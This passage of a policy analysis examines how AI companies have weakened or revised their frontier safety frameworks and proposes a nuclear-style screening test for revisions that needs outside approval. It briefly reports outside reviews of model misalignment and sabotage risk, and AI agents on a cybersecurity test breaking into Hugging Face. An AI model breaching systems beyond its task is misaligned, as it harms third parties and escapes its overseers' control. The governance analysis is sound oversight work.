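| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Repeat the full set of danger tests after three months of improvements to a model | Repeat them after six months |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release no model above "medium" risk; track persuasion as a danger | Consider releasing "high" risk models with safeguards; stop tracking persuasion |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Standard excludes all sophisticated insiders |
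| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Don't train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Carry out the company's own plans; recommend stronger measures to the whole industry |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Security level 2 for models that could cause severe harm if misused | A higher level, 2+, and earlier tracking of some risks |

#### Changing a rule after missing it

Anthropic made the first of these changes after finishing one round of tests three days past its own deadline. It found the delay in a review of its first year under the policy. It also found that its tests in one area weren't designed to show that a model with six times as much effective computing power would still be below the danger threshold, a safety buffer it had promised.

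Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic argued that the old schedule forced its staff to rush, and that the science wasn't mature enough to predict how large a buffer it needed. Anthropic concluded in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that its lapses in following the earlier version posed minimal risk and that it needed more flexibility.

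The reasons are plausible, three days is a trivial delay, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its lapses. But the company that missed the commitments also decided that they had been too strict. Millstone's operator, by contrast, had to persuade the NRC when it wanted to make its full-core offloads normal practice.

#### OpenAI drops persuasion

Under its first framework, OpenAI would not release a model with more than "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the revised version, OpenAI would consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released something similar.

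OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion because it didn't fit the new definition of severe harm. The company said it would address this risk through its terms of service, including limits on political campaigning, and by monitoring for misuse. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument for dropping persuasion unconvincing. He pointed out that OpenAI's original "critical" threshold described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. Terms of service would be a weak defence against such a model. Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible and much better on the risk of misaligned models inside the company. But it didn't consider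 the framework much of a commitment, because OpenAI hadn't specified how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

Persuasion has since partly returned because of legal requirements. OpenAI wrote its May 2026 framework to meet them, and one of the framework's four categories of risk is "harmful manipulation", which the EU's code of practice also names. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and hasn't restored the old threshold. It sets levels of danger only for the other three categories.

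#### Excluding insiders

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people from stealing the weights of its more dangerous models. The standard already excluded the hardest case, a highly sophisticated employee working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 of the company's safety framework, which took effect on 14 May 2025, extended that exclusion to every sophisticated insider. Anthropic first applied the standard to a model later that month.

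Anthropic called this a "minor revision" to a footnote. It argued that someone trying to build a biological weapon was more likely to trick the model into helping than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it. That is a legitimate argument about risk, but the change still isn't minor, because an employee with access is one of the more obvious threats to a secret. The timing also makes it fair to ask whether the company could have met the old standard, and the changelog doesn't include that information.

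#### Separating promises from recommendations

Anthropic made the largest retreat in February 2026. Until then, its core promise was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks "below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

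Version 3.0 split this promise into plans that Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do and recommendations for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that a developer whose AI can automate AI research be able to make a strong argument that even top-tier states couldn't steal the model to cause a catastrophe. At that capability level, Anthropic itself promises only ambitious security research, better monitoring and other specified work.

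Anthropic's reason is that it can't make the world safe alone. If it paused while less careful companies carried on, they would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It still promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with similar models can make a strong case for their models' safety and it can't yet do the same.

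The promise does not apply in a close race with careless competitors, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. Anthropic could reply that nobody should have relied on the old promise in that situation either, because it warned in earlier versions that it might weaken key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Anthropic is more honest about this in the new version. The new promise is still weaker, because a company that wanted to break the old one had to revise it publicly first, and now it only has to conclude that neither situation applies.

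The rewrite also requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports and, in some cases, have outsiders review them. Version 3.2, in April, strengthened the review requirement by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and requiring the Trust to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it removes information from the public version of a Risk Report. It also lets Anthropic show the complete version to as few as 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company has grown.

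#### A stronger framework at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind mostly made its framework stricter in version 3.1. It added "tracked capability levels", which trigger an assessment when a risk is significant but not yet severe. One covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness to undermine human control. The company also raised its security standard for models that people could badly misuse. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, explains that the new standard adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. A year earlier, Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its own standard covered.

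Google DeepMind only recommends these security levels. It can accept a lower level if it judges that level adequate, for example because other companies protect similar models to the same level. So the higher standard may have little effect unless competitors adopt it too.

### A threshold with three wordings

In less than five months, Anthropic twice revised its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 described this as compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. In April, version 3.1 clarified that this meant doubling the overall rate of AI progress, not just researchers' productivity.

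Under version 3.4, from July, an acceleration counts only if progress is twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. Suppose a shortage of chips would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools bring it back to normal. AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but this doesn't count because the overall rate hasn't changed.

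Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress isn't a sign of this. That makes sense, but it means AI could be doing much of the research without crossing the threshold. Outsiders also can't easily check a comparison with a world in which AI didn't help.

The company declared the threshold met despite the new wording. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a share filing that it had met the threshold, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress,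 not on observations of current models.

This is some evidence against the most cynical reading of the July revision, that Anthropic narrowed the definition to avoid ever meeting it. But meeting the threshold also has lighter consequences than it might have had before February. Anthropic must do the security and monitoring work in its plans, and get an outside review if it removes important information from a public Risk Report. It doesn't have to pause unless one of the two competitive situations applies.

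### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks with risk management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how the company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each of the 780 scores is accompanied by quotations from the framework, the reasoning behind the score and suggestions for improvement.

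Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. The gap between the median and the best combined score was widest for governance, where they were 20% and 75%.

The low scores partly reflect the researchers' choice of criteria, which they based on an earlier proposal by some of the same people. A company that disagreed with that proposal would score badly. The researchers also scored what companies wrote down, which may differ from what the companies do. The scores are for 2025 frameworks, so Anthropic's 34% predates its rewrite.

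Stelling and colleagues looked for revisions that had made a commitment less specific or less strong, and examined how those revisions affected the scores. They concluded that some commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification, though they didn't claim that every such revision was wrong. They argued that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat without a changelog and reasons for the changes.

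A company can also weaken its commitments without lowering its score. If it replaces a promise to pause with a promise to publish reports, its total could stay the same or even rise. The quotations are therefore more useful than the totals for judging a revision, because they show what the company had promised.

All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. This makes it harder to detect when a company weakens its framework, because it can keep the word "acceptable" and change what it accepts. The NRC had the same problem with the word "abnormal" in Millstone's safety report.

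The researchers also worried that measuring risk relative to competitors, as several companies did, could let standards weaken across the industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now all have such provisions. If each company may relax its standards when another does, the least careful company sets the baseline. The chains of cleared medical devices have the same weakness.

### What the law requires

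California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice rely on disclosure and do not require developers to get approval before changing their frameworks.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU code of practice, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties from August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
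| After a change | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | Much the same as California | Record how and why the framework changed; give it to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
| Regular review | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly, or sooner if the framework may no longer be adequate |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

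SB 53 applies these rules to developers that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. It doesn't define a "material" change or set a standard for the justification, so the developer makes the first judgement about both. A reactor operator also makes the first judgement when it screens a change, but it has eight criteria to apply. A developer can also use a new framework for up to 30 days before publishing it. Anthropic's promise to publish on or before the effective date is stricter than the law.

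California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The possibility of a fine makes published commitments more serious, but it also gives developers a reason to revise commitments they expect to miss and to write vague ones in the future.

The EU's code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The code's main advantage is that the AI Office gets the complete framework, while the public may get only a summary. An official can therefore compare the full old and new versions within days of a change and ask questions, but by then the company has already adopted the new one.

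The state laws could still face a federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. In May 2026 OpenAI was still writing its framework to comply with California's law.

A more immediate limit of California's SB 53 is that it may not cover the documents people care about most. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses the law's requirements in separate documents. OpenAI likewise says it complies through its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework. If the law covers only these compliance documents, either company could rewrite its better-known policy without having to justify the change under SB 53, as long as its compliance documents stayed the same.

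## A screening test for revisions to an AI safety framework

Current rules for revising a safety framework mostly concern what the developer publishes after a change. A test modelled on 10 CFR 50.59 would determine whether the developer may make the change without outside approval. Researchers have already proposed parts of such a test, mostly for AI models and the safety arguments behind them.

### Existing proposals

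Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, proposes linking frameworks to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a particular system is safe enough. Developers would keep adjusting their frameworks as they learned from these cases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case specify which events, such as a jump in capability, require a new assessment, and when the argument stops being valid. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes that developers compare each version of a system with earlier ones.

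Other proposals sort changes by importance. For robots and other AI systems with bodies, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests targeted tests after a minor change and possibly a full re-evaluation after a change to the system's core behaviour. For AI used by government agencies, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests asking whether an update changes the system's basic structure or the factors that drive its outputs, and requiring public notice if the change is material. *Update Opacity* (2026) sorts changes to high-risk AI by whether they could require a new assessment under the EU AI Act.

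METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* describes how an imaginary developer would revise its framework. A new version is complete only after the safety team has reviewed it, the management body has approved it, and the developer has justified every change and updated the changelog. These steps are sensible, but a developer could follow all of them and still remove the framework's most important safeguard.

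The closest existing work measures how developers disclose their revisions. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions by seven developers. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope or threshold, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section.

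Eight of the revisions came with an explanation from the developer. These explanations omitted 30% of the material changes and gave only the general subject of another 34%. Zhu therefore proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. Readers would then know what had changed, but the proposal wouldn't restrict which changes a developer could make.

Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, although Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. On a sample of 50 commitments, the codes from two other Claude models closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material and on their direction, but matched less closely on what the explanations had disclosed. This suggests that questions about the direction of a change can get consistent answers, though no second person coded the changes independently.

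### The baseline

The test below is an illustration assembled from the industrial rules. No developer or regulator uses it, and some of its details are arbitrary.

An AI developer's baseline would include its framework, compliance documents, published safety goals, and evaluation methods, which a reactor's safety report also includes. Otherwise the developer could move a promise to a document that the test didn't cover. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document, and Zhu found that Anthropic's announcement didn't mention the move.

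Every version of a framework also needs its own number. In early 2025 Meta replaced its framework with an altered file that had the same version number. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable existing ones, but the replacement covered only models that would exceed them.

The developer would compare each revision with the previous version and with a fixed reference version, much as the FDA recommends for updates to medical software. Ideally, the reference would be the last version that an outside reviewer had examined as a whole. If there is none, it could be the version in force on 1 January 2026, when California's law took effect. That date is arbitrary, but because it has passed, nobody can weaken a framework beforehand to get an easier baseline. Anthropic's reference would be version 2.2, which still contained its promise to pause.

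### Screening

The developer would then go through a marked-up copy of the revision and check whether any edit affects:

- a capability threshold, including which models and risks it covers
- a required safeguard
- a method of evaluation
- the right to make or block a decision
- a duty to report something

Screening a small revision needn't take long. Anthropic's marked-up copy of version 3.1 contains 15 blocks of edits. Zhu classed six as editorial, and the other nine made five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. Anthropic described the revision as two minor updates that didn't significantly change the policy's substance, along with some smaller edits for style and clarity. That may be fair, since a change can be material in Zhu's sense and still be small, but a developer that screened only its own summary could miss some of these changes.

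The nuclear rule for quality programmes lists changes that never count as reductions. A similar list for AI frameworks might include:

- correcting spelling, numbering, links or layout
- replacing a team's name with a description of its role, if readers can still tell who decides and the team keeps its authority
- deleting a repeated commitment, if the remaining copy is just as binding
- changing an example that only illustrates a rule
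- adding a commitment without weakening or replacing another

Zhu gives the example of a revision that replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". That phrase could refer to almost anyone, so the change wouldn't meet the condition on team names.

Zhu treats a list that follows "for example" as an illustration, but a list that follows "including" as part of the rule. So if a developer promises to test for dangers "including cyberattacks and biological weapons", it can't treat removing cyberattacks from the list as a harmless edit.

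### Eight questions

Any other edit that affects one of the five items would go to evaluation. The developer would answer eight questions in writing, comparing the revision with both baselines:

| | Question | Industrial source | Example from a real framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would a model have to be more dangerous, or the evidence stronger, before a threshold applied? | Reactor rule: no altering the design limits on barriers | Anthropic's July 2026 threshold for automated AI research |
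| 2 | Would weaker safeguards be enough at the same threshold? | Nuclear security plans: no decrease in effectiveness | Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders |
| 3 | Would the framework stop covering a risk, a type of model or a stage of development? | Reactor safety reports: no deleting material just to tidy up | OpenAI's removal of persuasion |
| 4 | Would a duty become optional or less firm? | Nuclear quality programmes: no reduction in commitments | A safety case that "will be updated" becomes one that "may be updated" |
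| 5 | Would the new testing method find less capability or risk in the same model? | Reactor rule: limits on new methods of evaluation | Longer gaps between Anthropic's full tests from 2024 |
| 6 | Would someone who can check or block a decision lose power, access or independence? | Nuclear quality programmes: limits on reorganisations | OpenAI's promise of outside research access becomes a discretionary clause |
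| 7 | Would the public, regulators or staff learn less, or learn it later? | 2020 aircraft act: duty to disclose safety critical information | Anthropic's right to show complete Risk Reports to fewer employees |
| 8 | Would a safeguard depend on a new condition, such as what competitors do? | Aircraft rule: the original assumptions must still hold | OpenAI's right to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |

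One "yes" would be enough to require outside agreement, however small the reduction, as under the nuclear rules for written plans. An improvement elsewhere wouldn't cancel a "yes", just as a reactor operator can't offset a worse accident by making it rarer.

Answering question 5 requires an experiment. Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model completes half of a set of hacking tasks. The developer normally gives the model ten attempts at each task, and the model completes 55% of them. Under a revised method that allows two attempts, the same model completes 42%, so the developer no longer has to add the safeguards. The developer can detect this difference by running both methods on the same model.

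Testing methods can easily understate what a model can do. In a review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and choosing the best. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

The answer to question 5 would still be "yes" if the new method found less capability because the method was more accurate than the old one. If the old hacking test had let models guess the answers, for example, the developer would explain that flaw to the reviewer.

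### After a "yes"

The developer couldn't put the reduction into effect until a reviewer outside the company had agreed to it. The developer would send the reviewer the marked-up text, its reasons, and its argument that the revised framework would still keep the risks acceptable. Silence wouldn't count as agreement, although it does for nuclear quality programmes.

As with drug warnings, a new safeguard could take effect immediately. If a revision adds one safeguard and removes another, the developer could introduce the new one and keep the old one until the reviewer decides whether it can be removed.

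The developer would keep its answers to all eight questions, including its reasons for each "no", so that inspectors could check them later. It would also publish Zhu's list of material changes, with the direction of each, and would publish any reductions before they took effect.

Weakened promises can't be added up like numbers, so the running total would be a public list of every reduction since the reference version, with the original wording beside the new. The reviewer would read the whole list before accepting another reduction. Anthropic's archive of its former safety goals suggests that keeping such a list is feasible.

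### Discoveries and changes approved in advance

A framework can also become inadequate even if its text doesn't change. Under a rule modeled on the Department of Energy's rule for discoveries, a developer would have to review its framework if a model showed a dangerous capability that the framework didn't cover, if someone defeated a required safeguard, or if a test stopped producing clear results.

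Anthropic reported a problem of the last kind on 10 February 2026. It had determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model didn't cross a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

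That was a reasonable response, but Anthropic chose it on its own. Under the discovery rule, Anthropic would have had a fixed time, perhaps a week, to decide whether its tests were still good enough. If they weren't, it would have had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold until Anthropic had better evidence or a reviewer agreed to something else.

Some changes are predictable enough to approve in advance. Tests of hacking ability become useless once models complete nearly every task, so a developer could get a plan approved for replacing any test on which models score above 90%. The plan would need to include a pass mark for the replacement test, such as a requirement that no model above the old test's threshold falls below the new one's.

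*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) develops a related idea for language models. A developer declares where an update may change a model's behaviour, then checks whether it changed anything else. The paper explains that a medical update could alter a tenth of a model's legal answers and still pass an ordinary accuracy test if the new answers were as accurate on average as the old ones. Framework revisions need a similar check, because a developer that announces a new threshold for biological weapons may also have edited the section on outside reviewers.

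### Three real revisions

#### Google DeepMind's research threshold

In September 2025 Google DeepMind revised a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zhu quotes both versions. The old one applied to a model that "can or has been used" to make progress substantially faster, "(e.g. 2x)", than in 2020–2024. The new one applies to a model that "has been used" to make progress substantially faster than "historical rates".

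The edit affects a capability threshold, so it goes to evaluation unless it is on the harmless list. Removing "e.g. 2x" might count as harmless because it was only an example, but it was also the only indication of what "substantially" meant. The other changes are clearly not harmless. "Historical rates" could refer to any period, and a model that could speed up research but hasn't yet done so no longer meets the definition.

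The answer to question 1 is therefore "yes". Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions, and it might have had a good reason to wait for evidence from actual use. But a capability threshold is meant to prompt action before the harm occurs, so a reviewer should ask what that reason was.

#### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy gets at least four "yes" answers. For some dangerous models, Anthropic's own plans require less than the old safeguards did (question 2). It dropped its commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards (question 3). It removed its general promise to pause and a promise to delete model weights in some circumstances (question 4). Its remaining promise to delay development depends on its competitors (question 8).

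The answer to question 7 is mainly "no", because the new Risk Reports give the public more information. Question 5 is harder to answer. The old policy required full tests after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of improvements, while the new one requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The text doesn't show which procedure would find more danger in the same model.

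Zhu found 86 material changes in this revision. Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. Under the test, Anthropic could have started publishing Risk Reports immediately, but it would have needed a reviewer's agreement before dropping its promise to pause.

The reviewer might well have agreed. GovAI concluded that, on balance, honesty about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow. It also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. A reviewer could consider that effect, but Anthropic's board has less reason to.

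#### Meta's rule on high-risk models

Meta's April 2026 revision is the hard case for this test. Under the old framework, Meta wouldn't release a model outside the company if tests showed that it reached the "high" risk threshold. The new framework allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate" or lower, but it also requires strong additional evidence that those safeguards can withstand attempts to defeat them.

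So Meta loosened the ban but now requires stronger proof. Suppose a model could seriously help someone build a chemical weapon, but filters block nearly all such requests. The old rule, read strictly, forbade releasing it. But Meta also had to reduce the risk to moderate levels under the old framework, and it might then have released the model. On that reading, the new rule is stricter because it requires more evidence about the filters.

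Zhu counts mixed changes like this one as weakened, and 54 of the material changes in the study were mixed. Excluding them lowers the share of changes that weakened a commitment from 75% to 70%, so this choice doesn't explain the overall pattern.

The illustrative test would give the same result for Meta. The answer to question 4 is "yes" because the revision makes an outright ban conditional. The requirement for stronger evidence could take effect immediately, but the ban would stay until a reviewer had looked at what evidence Meta would accept. The revision could well be an improvement if Meta's standard of evidence is demanding. The test's drawback is that Meta would have to wait even if the improvement were obvious.

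### Weaknesses of the test

#### No measure of "minimal"

The reactor rule allows small increases in risk partly because engineers can estimate radiation doses and accident frequencies. Nobody has comparable figures for catastrophes caused by AI, so a developer can't show that weakening a commitment adds only a little risk.

The illustrative test avoids this by requiring review of every reduction. The NRC abandoned a similarly strict standard for reactors in 1999, but framework revisions are much rarer than changes to reactors. The twelve revisions Zhu traced contained about 19 reductions each, few enough for a small team to read.

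This makes the workload manageable, but it doesn't help the reviewer decide which reductions matter. One of the 19 might be trivial and another disastrous, and without an agreed unit for comparing them, the reviewer would have to rely on judgement. No reply to this objection seems fully adequate.

#### Practice can weaken while the text stays the same

A developer could test its models less thoroughly without changing the text of its framework. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the tasks its policy named for testing whether models could work independently, without first revising the policy. It thought the new tasks were better and that the policy was unclear about whether this change required a revision. The new tasks may have been better, but a developer could replace a hard test with an easy one in the same way.

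Including testing procedures in the baseline would catch this kind of change, if the developer recognised it as a change. To catch changes the developer misses, the test could add a periodic review like the one in the nuclear rule for emergency plans. Under the eCFR text for newer plants, people with no direct responsibility for running the emergency programme must review it, generally every 12 months and in full at least every 24. They report to the company's managers, and the company keeps the results for five years. At an AI developer, such reviewers could compare the testing team's work with the commitments in the framework.

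The screening test works less well when deciding whether a promise has been kept is a matter of judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that various catastrophes are unlikely, and acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. A company could gradually accept weaker arguments without changing the framework's text or its procedures. Outsiders could detect this only by comparing the arguments over several years.

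#### Developers may promise less

If a company needs permission to weaken a promise, it has a reason not to make the promise. It may then promise only what it can already do, which would defeat one of the original purposes of safety frameworks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a person who helped METR develop the idea in 2023 recalls wanting frameworks that would make companies work urgently on reducing risks.

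A company could reduce the problem by separating binding commitments from goals, as Anthropic does with its Roadmap. It could then miss or lower a goal without outside agreement, as long as it published the old and new wording. It could also adopt new commitments on trial for a year before they became part of the baseline. If it temporarily couldn't keep a commitment, the reviewer could grant a short exemption with extra precautions, so that the company didn't have to delete the commitment permanently.

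These options would make ambitious promises less burdensome, but a company could label everything a goal. The test also can't fix a framework that was weak from the start. A developer that never promised to test for cyberattacks has no such promise to weaken and would pass easily, while one that promised a lot would have to keep asking for permission. Fixing that would take minimum requirements set by someone other than the developers, which a test of changes can't supply.

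## Whether change control can work for AI without a licensing regulator

The screening test in the previous section needs an outside reviewer who can refuse a change, and AI developers don't have one. For reactors, the NRC approves the first version of the safety basis, decides hard cases, inspects some self-approved changes, and punishes operators that break the rules. No single body does all of this for AI, though several could do parts of it.

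### Who could do the regulator's work

| | Approve the first version | Decide hard cases | Inspect self-approved changes | Punish violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's board | Yes, but as part of the company | Yes, but as part of the company | If directors ask for the files | Can replace executives |
| Outside evaluators | Can only give an opinion | Can only give an opinion | As far as the developer allows | Can publish criticism |
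| State attorneys general | No | Only by suing afterwards | Only by investigating | Can seek fines in court |
| EU AI Office | No | Can demand changes afterwards | Sees each full version | Fines |
| Insurers | Could refuse cover | Could set conditions | Could require access | Could raise prices or cancel |

Anthropic's board must already approve a revision before it takes effect. But under that rule, the board presumably approved dropping the company's promise to pause. Directors may hear mainly from the executives who want a change. Stelling and colleagues found that the median developer scored zero for having an executive dedicated to managing risk, and that seven of the twelve developers scored zero for involving internal auditors.

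California's attorney general can seek fines when a developer breaks its published framework, but can't approve the framework or rule on a doubtful change in advance. Lawsuits also tend to come after harm has occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. California could start by explaining which framework changes count as "material".

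The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the five. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, ask a provider to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine providers that refuse. But developers don't need its consent to revise a framework, and it has been able to impose fines only since August 2026, so it has had little time to build a record.

Insurers could make cover conditional on keeping certain safeguards, but they usually set prices using past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. The damage could also far exceed what a policy would pay, and the insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses above that amount.

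### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside evaluators have more of a record, much of it METR's. In October 2025 Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR reviewed that report in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Early the next year Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside the companies, which METR published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

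In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. METR then published an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. NRC reviewers also send weak applications back, but an operator can't make the proposed change until the reviewers are satisfied.

A review published on 20 October 2026 is a better test of what outsiders can do. It covered the part of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities or severe undetected misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

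For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report, and they called their work "relatively lightweight". They could check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence it presented, but couldn't investigate what it had left out.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

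Whether a risk stays low depends on why it is low. An inspector may correctly find that a nursery's upstairs windows are safe only because the children can't reach the latches, but the nursery still needs window locks before the children grow. A licensing regulator could require those locks by a certain date. METR could publish its doubts, but Anthropic didn't have to act on them.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues reported only minor changes after its feedback, none of which altered their conclusions.

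The terms have since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, according to an October 2026 report by Kanehiro Akinai for a Japanese news site.

An AI developer can still remove confidential information from an outside assessment. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. That is a reasonable compromise, but readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking the evidence.

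Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

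Gyges wrote in September, before the new terms, which address some of his worry about access but not his point about authority. He seems right that METR can't replace a regulator, though an evaluator with no authority can still find things the company missed.

METR also did not review the framework itself. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was explicitly not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic listed its recent policy changes in the introduction to the August report, but METR reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research. Under Amodei's September plan, embedded evaluators would verify that companies keep their safety commitments, which could include checking how companies revise them.

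### Why change control might not transfer

One objection is that change control protects an earlier judgement that something is good enough, and no regulator has made that judgement about an AI framework. A developer could therefore follow a perfect procedure for revising a framework that was bad to begin with.

Chemical companies can control changes to their plants without an approved design, but the federal rules don't limit how much more dangerous a company may make its plant. Surgical meshes were compared with earlier products, and most of these chains of comparison led back to products that no one had been required to prove effective. A fixed baseline for AI would similarly hold a developer to its old promises even if those promises were inadequate.

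Standards bodies could supply part of what is missing. Pistillo proposes that they define a common set of early warning abilities, which developers would use in place of their own loosely worded thresholds. Two observers with the same information should then be able to agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold. This would give outsiders a firmer standard to compare a revision with, though the standards bodies would not be approving the framework itself.

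Another objection is that the developer classifies its own changes and has an interest in how they are classified. The same is true of reactor operators, aircraft makers and medical device companies, and they have made serious mistakes. But a regulator can overrule them, as the FDA did when it decided that Olympus's redesigned duodenoscope had needed a new clearance.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was roughly a doubling of the rate of progress. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

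Anthropic may have been right, but when an estimate is that close to the threshold, whoever chooses between "below two" and "about two" has a lot of power, and here the developer chose. Outside review at least exposed the choice, and Anthropic declared the threshold met within days of METR's review, though it gave its own reasons.

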